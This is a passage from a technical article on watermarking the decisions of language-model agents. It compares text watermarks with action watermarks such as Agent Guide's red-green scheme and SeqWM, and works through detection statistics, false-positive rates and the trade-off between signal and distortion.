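# Watermarking the actions of language-model agents

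## Agents, their action logs, and why text watermarks do not cover them

An action watermark is a statistical signal, readable only with a secret key, in what a language-model agent chooses to do, such as which tool it calls or which move it makes in a simulated household. Many papers call this a "behavioural watermark". The idea comes from text watermarking, which hides a similar signal in a model's choice of words and is now used by several large AI companies in their products. Research on action watermarks is newer. Almost all of it dates from April 2025 to October 2026 and consists of prototypes that their designers tested on benchmarks.

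### The agent loop

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step instead of answering once. At each step, the model receives an observation, such as the user's request, and chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the result becomes the next observation. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

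*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a ticket purchase as an example. A user who has already mentioned a window seat and a budget of $300 writes "book a ticket". The agent can search, book, pay, check in or modify a booking. These five options are its candidate set, the finite list of actions open to it at that moment, and picking one is a decision. If the agent picks "book", it must also fill in the arguments of the call, which are the details the booking tool needs, such as the seat and the price limit. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of decisions and observations, from the first request to the last result.

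Huang and colleagues strictly separate an agent's decision ("what to do") from its execution ("how to do it"). An action watermark is embedded in the decision. If an agent changes a seat from window to aisle, it alters an argument of the action but not the decision itself.

### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the simplest widely known scheme. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the text just before that point to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely to be chosen. Because the split changes from position to position, no single word becomes conspicuously common.

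Anyone with the key can later act as the verifier, recomputing the splits and counting the green tokens. If the green part is half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green by chance. Marked text has more, and the verifier must decide how large an excess is too large to be due to chance.

The usual yardstick is the z-score, the excess divided by the typical size of chance fluctuations. Take 100 choices, each with a 50% chance of landing in the favoured part if there is no watermark. The expected number of hits is 50, and the standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 5. A record with 65 hits is 15 above expectation, so its z-score is 3. For T choices with chance p₀ of a lucky hit and h hits observed, the formula is

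z = (h − T·p₀) / √(T·p₀·(1 − p₀)).

A p-value turns the score into a probability: how often would an unmarked record score at least this high? For a z-score of 3 the answer is about 0.0013, or one time in 740. (It is a common mistake to read this as the probability that the record is unmarked, which also depends on how many marked records there are to begin with.)

The verifier's threshold determines the false positive rate. If the verifier flags every record with a z-score above 3, it will wrongly flag about 0.13% of unmarked records, or about 1,300 on a platform with a million unmarked logs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate their test with a stricter threshold of 4, which corresponds to about 3 false positives in 100,000. If the vocabulary is split evenly between green and red tokens, a text needs at least 16 tokens to reach that threshold, and a 16-token text reaches it only if every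 token is green.

Sixteen tokens make up about a sentence, but an agent can make fewer than sixteen decisions in a whole task, and six hits out of six give a z-score of only 2.4. The formula also treats the choices as independent. An, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* that an agent's successive actions typically depend on one another, so the simple test underestimates the role of chance and produces too many false positives.

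How much watermark signal a single choice can carry depends on its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. In bits, entropy is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over the options, where p is each option's probability. Two equally likely options give exactly 1 bit. In the ticket example, Huang and colleagues assign the five actions probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, which gives about 2.1 bits. If the agent were instead 99% certain to search and 1% likely to book, the entropy would fall to 0.08 bits, and the choice could carry almost no signal. Low entropy limits text watermarks too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a routine loop in the programming language C. After the first few tokens of either, people and models will continue in much the same way.

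### Text watermarking in 2026

Text watermarks are now in wide commercial use, largely because European law has begun to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. Google uses SynthID-Text to watermark text from its Gemini models, and An and colleagues note that Google evaluated it on nearly twenty million live Gemini responses. The detector can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", according to Google's documentation.

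Anthropic's Claude models use a version of the same method, which the company described in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026). The key and a few preceding words replace the random number that would otherwise settle a choice between near-equal candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark cannot influence the text where only one continuation is right, such as "4" after "2 + 2 =". For the same reason, code generally carries less of the watermark than prose, although comments and other arbitrary wording in the code can still carry some. Anthropic also warns that detection works poorly on short samples.

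Anthropic's marking scheme covers the text that agents built on Claude produce. Its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists the API and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the covered products. Detection is still in private preview, open to some enterprises and to bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

OpenAI followed on October 5, 2026 with a watermark named textGrain. It is the default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union and an option for programmers elsewhere. Xiang Li, first author of the technical paper, explained the principle to Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview for a Chinese science newspaper. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold" as the next word. In Li's simplified version, half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower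 it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but a verifier who knows which key was used can look for the shift.

Published detection rates indicate how much text such a signal needs. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where the wording is less free. Editing also lowers detection rates. Fan reports that detection for one set of 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant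 limitations.

Text watermarking methods are still improving. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a watermark and detector, published on December 2, 2026, that reach detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These are good results for running prose, but an action log contains very little of it.

### What the log leaves out

Before an agent searches for flights, the model may write a paragraph of reasoning. A text watermark biases the word choice in that paragraph, perhaps producing "I should look up" instead of "let me check", but either phrase leads to the same search. An and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of units. One decision spans many tokens, and a small bias on each token mostly changes the phrasing, with little effect on which action the agent takes.

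The log then discards the phrasing. Huang and colleagues give the example of a social media agent whose model writes that Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration. The platform may record only two events, a bookmark and a tag, so the sentence is lost along with any watermark it held. The log does keep the structured call, but Anthropic describes this sort of output as leaving no room for a choice of words. A tool's name, for example, has only one correct spelling. *On Protecting Agentic Systems’ Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system named AgentWM, adds that forcing a watermark onto a tool call can break the call.

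An outside verifier may not get to see the model's text at all. Wang and colleagues surveyed 29 commercial agent platforms and frameworks and sorted them by what each one shows by default:

| What the platform shows | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The full token-level trace, including the model's reasoning | 3 | LangGraph, Langfuse, PydanticAI |
| The sequence of actions and summarised reasoning, without the raw text | 24 (82.8%) | Coze, Dify, Microsoft Copilot Studio |
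| Little beyond the final output | 2 | Devin, Workday Illuminate |

An and colleagues cite 82.8% as the share of platforms that expose only the final stream of actions. This overstates the survey's finding, because by Wang and colleagues' definition, the 24 platforms in the middle group also show summaries of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also place the agent service Manus in that group, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as hiding its internal execution completely. A text watermark is still of little use on these platforms, because a summary replaces the tokens that held the original signal, and a verifier cannot count the green tokens without the original text.

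However, the survey concerns what is visible by default, and limited visibility is mainly a problem for outsiders. A company that runs its own agent can store the complete transcript and test it with an ordinary text detector. Text watermarks also remain useful for the prose an agent delivers at the end, such as a report or an email. When Huang and colleagues ran SynthID-Text alongside their own action watermark on tool-use tasks, the text detector still found the text watermark 96.6% of the time, and the action watermark decoded correctly every time. The agent's decisions still need a separate watermark because text watermarks cover a different part of the record.

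One advantage of putting the watermark in the agent's decisions is that a log of tool calls will show which tools the agent called, even if other information is missing. Platforms need that record for purposes such as billing. When the agent has several reasonable options at a step, the key can directly influence or settle the choice among them, and the log will include the result.

### Where researchers test action watermarks

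Three simulated environments recur throughout the research. They differ in what counts as an action, how many decisions a task takes, and whether there is a right answer.

ToolBench is a large collection of tasks that an agent must solve by calling tools drawn from thousands of real web services. An automatic evaluator executes the agent's calls and judges whether the agent has fulfilled the instruction.

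In ALFWorld, an agent does simulated household chores through text. It reads a description of its surroundings and picks moves such as walking to a shelf, taking an object or heating it. In Huang and colleagues' runs without a watermark, a solved task took about 20 decisions on the standard test set, compared with about 7 on ToolBench. The longer ALFWorld tasks give a watermark signal more decisions over which to build up, but they also give a small disturbance more chances to derail the task.

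OASIS simulates social media platforms modelled on Twitter and Reddit, where agents post, comment, repost and follow one another as their feeds change. There is no single correct action here, so Huang and colleagues had a language model grade the agents on qualities such as coherence and staying in character.

Results from the same environment are not always comparable. An and colleagues capped their ToolBench tasks at six steps and used open models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their OASIS test followed one user agent and three background characters for 100 simulation steps, while Huang and colleagues collected 100 trajectories on each of the two simulated platforms, half of them without a watermark.

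### What an action watermark would be for

The first proposed use of action watermarks was to trace agents that do harm. *Agent Guide* (2025), by Kaibo Huang and three co-authors, suggests using them to identify malicious agents in cybersecurity, and the later *AgentMark* paper extends this to impersonation, automated disinformation and large-scale manipulation. For example, if a network of accounts flooded a forum with coordinated posts, and the agents behind them carried a watermark encoding a deployment number, an investigator with the forum's logs and the right key could link the accounts to the customer who runs them. This only works if someone has watermarked the agents. A provider can mark the agents it rents out and so catch a customer who misuses them, but a person who builds a harmful agent from freely available parts has no reason to mark it.

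A more commercial aim is to prove ownership. A company that suspects a rival of running its agent without permission could test the rival's logs for its own key. Part of the money at stake is the cost of training data. An and colleagues cite about $100 for a single high-quality software-engineering trajectory and about $8 for a tool-use dialogue. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) also aims to trace an agent's origin and protect intellectual property, but it cautions that a watermark signals provenance and does not replace an authentication system.

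Detecting copies is harder, because the copy is a different model. In an imitation attack, someone queries a company's agent many times, records what it does and trains a cheaper model on the recordings. To test this, Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on specialised tasks until it passed 68.7% of them. They then collected that agent's visible actions, had another model reconstruct the missing reasoning, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the result. This raised the fresh copy's pass rate from 41.8% to 65.2%, about 95% of the original agent's rate.

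To expose such a copy, the watermark has to survive the training. The verifier checks whether the suspect model's actions still show the original agent's habits, including those that the key introduced. Wang and colleagues also give each customer's trajectories a different combination of marks, so that the verifier can trace a copy to the account that collected the data.

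## Raising the probability of secretly chosen actions

The most direct way to watermark an agent's decisions is to apply the green-and-red scheme from text watermarking to actions. At each decision, the agent's software uses a secret key to select some of the available actions and makes the agent more likely to take one of them. *Agent Guide* introduced this method in April 2025. The watermark is biased, meaning it changes the probabilities of the agent's actions.

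### One decision, step by step

*Agent Guide* simulates a social media user with a fixed persona and a memory of past events. At the start of each round, a language model invents an event, such as the user coming across a travel post. The software then prompts the model for the probability of each response on a fixed list. These stated probabilities, which add up to 1, are called the elicited distribution. This step is needed because most agents run on commercial models, and the agents' builders cannot see the real probabilities behind a choice of action.

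Next, the software combines the secret key with the round number to select the keyed subset, the part of the list it will favour in this round. The same two inputs determine the size of the subset and the strength of the bias, γ, each of which has a set minimum. The software multiplies the probability of each behaviour in the subset by 1 + γ, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and uses them to draw a behaviour at random. The model then fills in the details, such as a tag for a bookmark, and the software saves the outcome to memory.

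The table below shows one round with the six behaviours from the paper's experiment. The probabilities are invented. The keyed subset is liking, sharing and downloading, and γ is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Stated probability | In the subset? | After multiplying | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 0.30 | no | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Liking | 0.25 | yes | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Bookmarking | 0.15 | no | 0.15 | 0.125 |
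| Commenting | 0.15 | no | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Sharing | 0.10 | yes | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Downloading | 0.05 | yes | 0.075 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The chance of a hit (a choice from the keyed subset) rises from 40% to 50%. In general, if the subset starts with a total probability of q, the bias raises it to

q(1 + γ) / (1 + γq).

The next round has a new number and therefore a new subset, so no behaviour stays favoured for long.

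To test a log, the verifier rebuilds the subset for every round, counts the hits and computes the z-score given earlier. The expected hit rate p₀ is the size of the subset divided by the size of the list, here 3/6. The platform does not have to store the stated probabilities, because the test does not use them. However, the verifier needs to know which round each record came from, and the count will be wrong if earlier records are missing. The test gives only a yes or no answer and does not recover an identifier.

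### The red-green version

Later papers often test their own watermarks against a variant of this scheme called red-green watermarking. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the software adds 2.0 to the logits of half the candidate actions. Logits are raw scores that software exponentiates and normalises to get probabilities, so adding 2.0 multiplies an action's probability by e², or about 7.4, before renormalisation. This is the same operation as in *Agent Guide* with a strength of 6.4. A strength of 0.5 corresponds to a logit bias of only 0.41.

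If an agent had no preference among its options, a bias of 2.0 would make it pick a secretly chosen action 88% of the time (7.4 divided by 8.4). Huang and colleagues measured rates of 71.9% on the standard ALFWorld tasks, 71.5% on ALFWorld tasks unlike the standard ones, and 67.0% on ToolBench.

The gap probably exists because agents often strongly prefer one action. The next table shows the calculation for a choice between two actions when the key is equally likely to favour either one.

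| Agent's preference | Entropy (bits) | Hit rate if the key favours the preferred action | Hit rate if it favours the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 70% / 30% | 0.88 | 94.5% | 76.0% | 85.3% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.47 | 98.5% | 45.1% | 71.8% |
| 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 99.9% | 6.9% | 53.4% |

If an agent already takes an action 90% of the time, the bias can raise that probability by at most 10 percentage points. When the key favours the other action, the bias raises its probability from 10% to 45%. This is a large change in behaviour, but it still produces a hit less than half the time.

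Real logs contain a mixture of such cases. An average of 71.9% could also come from a mix of completely free and completely forced decisions, with about four in ten forced. The same calculation for ToolBench gives more than half forced. The stated probabilities also suggest that the agent had less freedom on ToolBench, where their average entropy was 1.4 to 2.0 bits across the standard task types, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 bits across the ALFWorld ones. These averages overstate the agent's freedom because Huang and colleagues included only decisions in which their own watermark had embedded at least one bit, which leaves out many of the nearly forced ones.

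The difference between the two benchmarks also appears with a newer model. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the red-green rule with the same settings to GPT-5.4-mini, but made the keyed subset depend on the agent's preceding action instead of the round number. The z-scores for the two ALFWorld test sets, each pooled over all its tasks, were about 37 and 34. On ToolBench, the average z-score over six groups of tasks was 2.7, and one group scored 0.65. Much of this gap is due to task length, since the ALFWorld tasks took about 27 steps each and the ToolBench tasks about two.

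### The original experiment

*Agent Guide* tested its watermark on six personas, each combining an activity level (active or inactive) with a mood (calm, joyful or sad). Every persona went through 50 rounds with the watermark and 50 without it, and the experimenters ran the whole experiment twice. The key was 2025, the minimum strength was 0.5, the smallest permitted subset contained three of the six behaviours, and a z-score above 2 counted as a detection.

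The 12 marked runs scored between 3.96 and 4.81, and the 12 unmarked runs between 0 and 1.41, so in this setting the verifier could tell marked agents from unmarked ones every time. These scores are from the paper's results table; a few are different in its text.

Given 50 rounds and an expected hit rate of one half, each published score corresponds to a whole number of hits. For example, a score of 4.53 means 41 hits. The marked runs range from 39 to 42 hits, and the unmarked runs range from 25 to 30.

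A strength of 0.5 is too weak to produce these results. If the six behaviours were equally likely, it would raise the hit rate from 50% to 60%. That would give 30 hits in 50 and a z-score of 1.41, equal to the highest score from an unmarked agent, and the verifier would miss the watermark. Reaching 41 hits from equal probabilities takes a strength of about 3.6, roughly seven times the stated minimum.

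The actual strength was probably far above 0.5 in many rounds. With uneven probabilities, a strength of 0.5 could give 41 hits, but only if the keyed subsets held about 75% of the agent's probability before any bias. An unmarked agent with the same preferences would then average 37 or 38 hits and a z-score of about 3.6, and none of the unmarked runs came close. The method allows higher strengths because 0.5 is only a minimum, and the key and round number can produce a larger value. A scheme built with a fixed strength of 0.5 is unlikely to score as high. A strength of 3.6 also changes the agent's behaviour substantially. With six equally likely behaviours, it would raise the probability of each one in the keyed subset from 17% to 27% and lower each of the others to 6%.

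The number of hits also varies unusually little between marked runs. If every round had an independent 81% chance of a hit, the standard deviation would be 2.8, but the observed value is only 0.9. This may be because the strength was so high in some rounds that the outcome was almost certain.

The paper reports that active personas carried a stronger signal, and suggests that they gave the watermark more opportunities by interacting more often. This explanation is doubtful because every persona made exactly 50 decisions per run. The difference in signal is also well within chance, since the active personas produced 246 hits in 300 decisions and the inactive ones produced 242.

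### When unmarked agents score too high

The z-score is reliable only if the expected hit rate used to compute it is accurate. Dividing the subset's size by the list's size gives the expected hit rate for an unmarked agent only if the key's selections are unrelated to the agent's habits.

Suppose the key always favoured the same three behaviours, and they happened to be browsing, liking and commenting. The agent in the first table chooses one of these 70% of the time without a watermark. In 50 rounds, it would average 35 hits and a z-score of 2.8, and the verifier would wrongly flag it about 78% of the time. A false flag would be even more likely with a longer log, since the average z-score would rise to 5.7 over 200 rounds.

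The test can also miss a real watermark. If the subset contained the agent's three least likely behaviours, with a total probability of 30%, a watermark of strength 0.5 would raise the hit rate only to 39%. The marked agent would average a z-score of −1.5, as if it were avoiding the subset.

*Agent Guide* largely avoids this problem by changing the subset every round. If the selection is truly random, each behaviour is in the subset half the time, so an unmarked agent's expected hit rate is 50% whatever its habits. The protection weakens when subsets repeat. For example, if the round number restarts with every task and each task takes six rounds, the same six subsets are used in every task. For the agent in the first table, the expected hit rate over those six subsets would typically be about 5 percentage points above or below 50%. Over 200 tasks, this would shift the z-score by about 3.

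Repetition also causes false positives when the subset depends on what the agent has just done, because the same situation then always produces the same subset. For example, in a log of 50 decisions, an unmarked agent might meet ten situations five times each and always respond to a given situation in the same way. The verifier counts 50 hits or misses, but only ten are independent. The chance of a false positive at a threshold of 2 is then 17%, compared with 1.6% for 50 independent decisions. An and colleagues name this reuse of subsets as one source of false positives.

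Gao and colleagues found evidence that such errors occur in practice when they tested red-green logs with a wrong key, which should give scores that average about zero. On the less familiar ALFWorld tasks, the average over three repetitions was 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.55, so at least one of the three must have exceeded 2, the paper's threshold. One group of ToolBench tasks averaged −1.94. With three repetitions, chance alone would rarely move an average more than about 1.2 from zero. One would expect both results if the wrong key's subsets happened to match the agent's habits, or go against them, in the same way each time.

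The unmarked runs in *Agent Guide* are harder to interpret. None of the 12 scored below zero, although nearly half should have by chance. Together they contain 332 hits in 600 decisions, and the pooled z-score is 2.6, above the paper's own threshold. If the figures are correct, they suggest that the key slightly favoured the agents' usual behaviour. Alternatively, the table may omit minus signs, since the average score of 0.75 is close to the 0.79 expected from chance scores with their signs removed. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

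The 12 unmarked runs also give little evidence about the false positive rate, which the paper puts at less than 5%. If the true rate were 5%, 12 unmarked runs would produce no false positives 54% of the time, and even at 10% this would happen 28% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a false positive. All 12 runs also used the same key, so they cannot show how much the rate varies between keys.

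The high detection scores did not recur in a later comparison, in which An and colleagues ran *Agent Guide* with three small open models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and OASIS. None of the nine combinations reached a z-score of 2, and six were below zero, with the lowest at −2.17. They were testing a rival to their own method, and a weak bias would be enough to explain a missed watermark. But a marked agent can also score below zero if the expected hit rate does not match its usual behavior. Instead of using the formula, their own detector scores the same log with many random keys to find what scores chance would produce.

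## How a small bias adds up over many decisions

A watermark that barely changes any single decision can still be easy to detect in a long log. The number of extra decisions that match the watermark grows in proportion to the total number of decisions, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that total.

### The square-root rule

Suppose an unmarked agent picks an action from the keyed subset with probability p₀, and a marked agent does so with probability p₁. Over T decisions, the marked agent makes T·(p₁ − p₀) extra hits on average. Putting this excess into the z-score formula gives an expected score of

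√T · (p₁ − p₀) / √(p₀·(1 − p₀)).

If the watermark raises the hit rate from 50% to 60%, 100 decisions give an expected 10 extra hits against a standard deviation of 5, for an expected z-score of 2. An expected score of 4 requires 400 decisions, which give 40 extra hits against a standard deviation of 10. If the watermark raised the hit rate only half as much, it would need four times as many decisions to reach the same score.

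The number of tasks needed depends on the environment. Gao and colleagues measured about 1.4 usable decisions per task on ToolBench, counting only those where the agent had at least two options and did not end the task, and 23 to 25 decisions per task on ALFWorld. The next table shows what is needed to reach an expected z-score of 4 if an unmarked agent's hit rate is 50%.

| Hit rate with the watermark | Decisions | ALFWorld tasks (25 decisions each) | ToolBench tasks (1.4 decisions each) |
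|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,600 | 64 | 1,143 |
| 60% | 400 | 16 | 286 |
| 70% | 100 | 4 | 72 |
| 80% | 45 | 2 | 32 |
| 90% | 25 | 1 | 18 |

The results in the ToolBench column would be better for an agent that takes more steps per task. Huang and colleagues recorded roughly 7 decisions per solved task, so 400 decisions would take about 57 tasks.

If the expected score is 4, about half of all marked logs will score below 4, and a verifier that uses 4 as its threshold will miss them. With a hit rate of 60%, catching 95% of marked logs at that threshold takes about 790 decisions.

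*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* derives the same square-root rule and adds a correction for errors in reading the log. If the verifier mistakes a hit for a miss, or the reverse, in a fraction ρ of decisions, the expected z-score is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. An error rate of 10% would raise the number of decisions needed from 400 to 625.

### Eight keyed subsets per decision

An and colleagues built their watermark, SeqWM (May 2026), around this accumulation. It derives its keyed subsets from the agent's last three actions instead of the round number, so the verifier does not need a decision's position in the log. The first three decisions carry no watermark because they lack a full history.

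SeqWM also draws eight keyed subsets for each decision, usually of three actions each. For every candidate action, the software counts how many of the subsets contain it. If the count is s, the number of subsets is m and the strength is γ, the software multiplies the action's probability by

e^(γ·s/m)

and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This operation is an exponential tilt. At the published strength of 2, an action in all eight subsets has its probability multiplied by 7.4, an action in four of them by 2.7, and an action in none by 1.

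The table applies the tilt to the ticket-booking example, with invented subset counts.

| Action | Stated probability | Subsets containing it (of 8) | Multiplier | Probability after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.40 | 5 | 3.49 | 0.415 |
| Book | 0.25 | 4 | 2.72 | 0.202 |
| Pay | 0.15 | 6 | 4.48 | 0.200 |
| Check in | 0.12 | 3 | 2.12 | 0.076 |
| Modify | 0.08 | 6 | 4.48 | 0.107 |

Searching is still the most likely action, but paying is now about as likely as booking. The average chance that a given subset contains the chosen action rises from 59.3% to 61.9%. This increase is much smaller than in the red-green scheme, but the verifier now has eight subsets to check per decision.

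### The price of detection

An and colleagues measure the change in the agent's behaviour by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(b) is the original probability of action b and P′(b) is its probability after the tilt, the divergence is the sum over all actions of

P′(b) · ln(P′(b) / P(b)).

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the ticket example, it is 0.026 nats. It equals the average evidence for the watermark, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one marked decision gives to someone who knows both sets of probabilities.

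The formulas for SeqWM assume that the bias is small and that the agent's options are about equally likely. Under those assumptions, the tilt raises the hit rate for each subset by γ·p₀·(1 − p₀)/m. With T scored decisions, the verifier makes T·m checks and expects T·γ·p₀·(1 − p₀) extra hits. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(T·m·p₀·(1 − p₀)), gives the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the expected z-score:

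SNR = γ · √(T·p₀·(1 − p₀) / m).

The divergence for each decision is

KL = γ²·p₀·(1 − p₀) / (2m).

Squaring the first formula and comparing it with the second gives

SNR² = 2 · T · KL.

The squared signal is about twice the total divergence over the trajectory. An expected z-score of 4 therefore requires about 8 nats of divergence, whether the watermark spreads the distortion over many decisions or concentrates it in a few. The rule also fits the earlier examples with one subset, if the agent has no preference between the keyed actions and the rest. Raising the hit rate from 50% to 60% produces a divergence of 0.020 nats per decision, or 8.1 nats over 400 decisions. Raising it to 90% produces a total of 9.2 nats over 25 decisions.

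The number of subsets does not change the trade-off between squared signal and divergence. Going from one subset to eight at the same strength cuts both to an eighth, and a designer could get the same result with one subset and a weaker tilt. An and colleagues state this and justify the extra subsets on other grounds, including resistance to missing steps and a finer scale of scores. A log with ten scored decisions can have only 11 different scores with one subset but 81 with eight, so ties are less common with eight.

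One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the formulas. They increased the strength from 0.5 to 3. The version with eight subsets became detectable on all three models at a strength of 2, while a version with one subset stayed at chance throughout. They conclude that detection needs the redundant subsets, but by their formula, one subset should give a z-score about 2.8 times as high as eight subsets at the same strength. The two versions probably differed in some other way.

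The trade-off between signal and divergence gets worse when the agent strongly prefers one action. If two actions have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the same small-bias calculation gives a squared signal of only 0.7 times the total divergence, instead of twice. This is partly because counting hits gives a surprising choice no more weight than a predictable one.

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing the agent's probabilities in the log, so that the verifier can weigh each choice by its likelihood. Its system, AgentAnchor, also sets the distortion directly, increasing the tilt at each marked decision until the divergence reaches a fixed budget of 0.4 nats. For comparison, the SeqWM formula gives at most 0.06 nats per decision at the published settings, but it leaves out the minimum probability that SeqWM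 also imposes on each action.

Rahaman and colleagues recalculated the tilt for 2,375 logged ALFWorld decisions to see what a smaller budget would do. The tilt goes in one of two directions, depending on the bit it carries, and they measured how easily a verifier could tell the two directions apart.

| Budget per marked decision (nats) | Average separation between the two directions (nats) | Average share of probability moved |
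|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1.62 | 38% |

The separation stays close to four times the budget, as theory predicts for a small tilt. Cutting the budget to an eighth of its size therefore removes almost nine-tenths of the evidence, but the software still moves 15% of the probability from some actions to others.

### Testing a log with wrong keys

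The calculations so far treat every check as independent. This assumption fails in real logs because actions depend on earlier ones and subsets recur. An and colleagues add that neighbouring histories overlap.

Repetition is the main problem. When a history and the action after it recur, the verifier only repeats the same eight checks and gets the same results. Different histories have unrelated subsets if the key is random and the unmarked log is fixed, even when the actions in the log depend closely on one another.

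One remedy is to count each repeated combination of history and action only once. Gao and colleagues do this for their own watermark, which lets them calculate exact p-values. But a repetitive log then has fewer decisions to test.

SeqWM keeps the repetitions and measures their effect. The verifier first scores the log with the real key, then draws a large number of random keys and scores the same log with each of them. The wrong keys face the same repeated actions and the same habits, so their scores show how much variation to expect by chance. If M is the number of wrong keys, the p-value is

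p = (1 + number of wrong keys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1).

This p-value is valid for a log of any length. If nobody used the real key to produce the log, the real key and the M wrong keys are all random keys drawn in the same way, with no connection to the log. They are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities, so the real key is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking. With ties counting against it, it ranks in the top k with a probability of at most k/(M + 1). A p-value of α or less requires the real key to rank in the top α·(M + 1), so the probability of a false positive is at most α.

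The proof assumes nothing about how the agent behaves and holds for any way of scoring the log. AgentAnchor, for example, uses the same test with its likelihood score.

The number of wrong keys limits how small the p-value can be. With 1,000 wrong keys, the lowest possible value is 1/1,001, or just under 0.001, even if the real key scores far higher than all of them. A platform that wanted at most one false positive per million logs would need at least 999,999 wrong keys. For a log of 400 scored decisions and eight subsets, testing that many keys would take about 3.2 billion checks.

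The guarantee is also an average over randomly drawn keys, but an owner will typically keep one key and test many logs with it. A key that happens to favour a common habit could produce false positives in many unmarked logs. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* reports testing 200 owner keys, each on 30 unmarked groups of trajectories from each of two models. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the measured rates were 0.70% and 0.62%.

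These averages support the theory. The audit is less informative about individual keys, because a single false positive in 30 tests is already a rate of 3.3%. The median key had no false positives and the key at the 90th percentile had one, about what one would expect if all the keys were equally good.

### What SeqWM detected

An and colleagues tested SeqWM with small versions of Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen. They set the threshold at a p-value of 0.01 and used 1,000 wrong keys. The table gives the z-scores, with unmarked agents and *Agent Guide* for comparison.

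| Environment | Model | SeqWM | *Agent Guide* | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Gemma | 7.77 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| ToolBench | LLaMA | 9.22 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| ToolBench | Qwen | 5.48 | −1.47 | 0.08 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 9.45 | 0.89 | −0.93 |
| ALFWorld | LLaMA | 10.18 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 11.44 | −2.17 | 0.21 |
| OASIS | Gemma | 4.67 | −1.06 | −0.14 |
| OASIS | LLaMA | 5.16 | −1.06 | −0.24 |
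| OASIS | Qwen | 2.53 | 1.01 | 0.15 |

SeqWM passed the threshold in all nine cases, while *Agent Guide* stayed near chance. In eight of the nine, SeqWM's p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 wrong keys. The ninth, Qwen on OASIS, only just passed, with a published p-value of 0.010. That corresponds to 10/1,001, so nine wrong keys scored at least as high as the real one.

The paper also compares the measured number of extra hits with the number its formula predicts. The last two columns below show each prediction as a z-score, next to the average for the three models.

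| Environment | Extra hits predicted | Extra hits measured | Measured / predicted | z-score implied by the prediction | Average measured z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 193.0 | 216.8 | 1.12 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| ALFWorld | 348.5 | 318.1 | 0.91 | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| OASIS | 43.8 | 62.4 | 1.42 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The formula assumes a small bias, but the agreement is good even at a strength of 2. With eight subsets, most actions belong to a similar number of them, so their multipliers partly cancel when the software rescales the probabilities. SeqWM's minimum probability may also improve the fit by making the agent's options more equally likely.

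These scores combine many tasks. The ToolBench runs covered 200 queries, and a six-step task allows at most 24 checks after the three steps without a watermark, too few to produce 217 extra hits. The predicted gaps imply that the verifier scored at least 386 decisions on ToolBench and 697 on ALFWorld.

The small models may have made detection easier. Gao and colleagues left a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model out of their own ToolBench experiments because it could not reliably choose among the dozens of tools available. When an agent cannot tell its tools apart, more options look equally good to it, so the watermark can influence more of its choices. A more capable agent could have clearer preferences and produce a weaker signal over the same number of tasks.

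### Why verifiers pool trajectories

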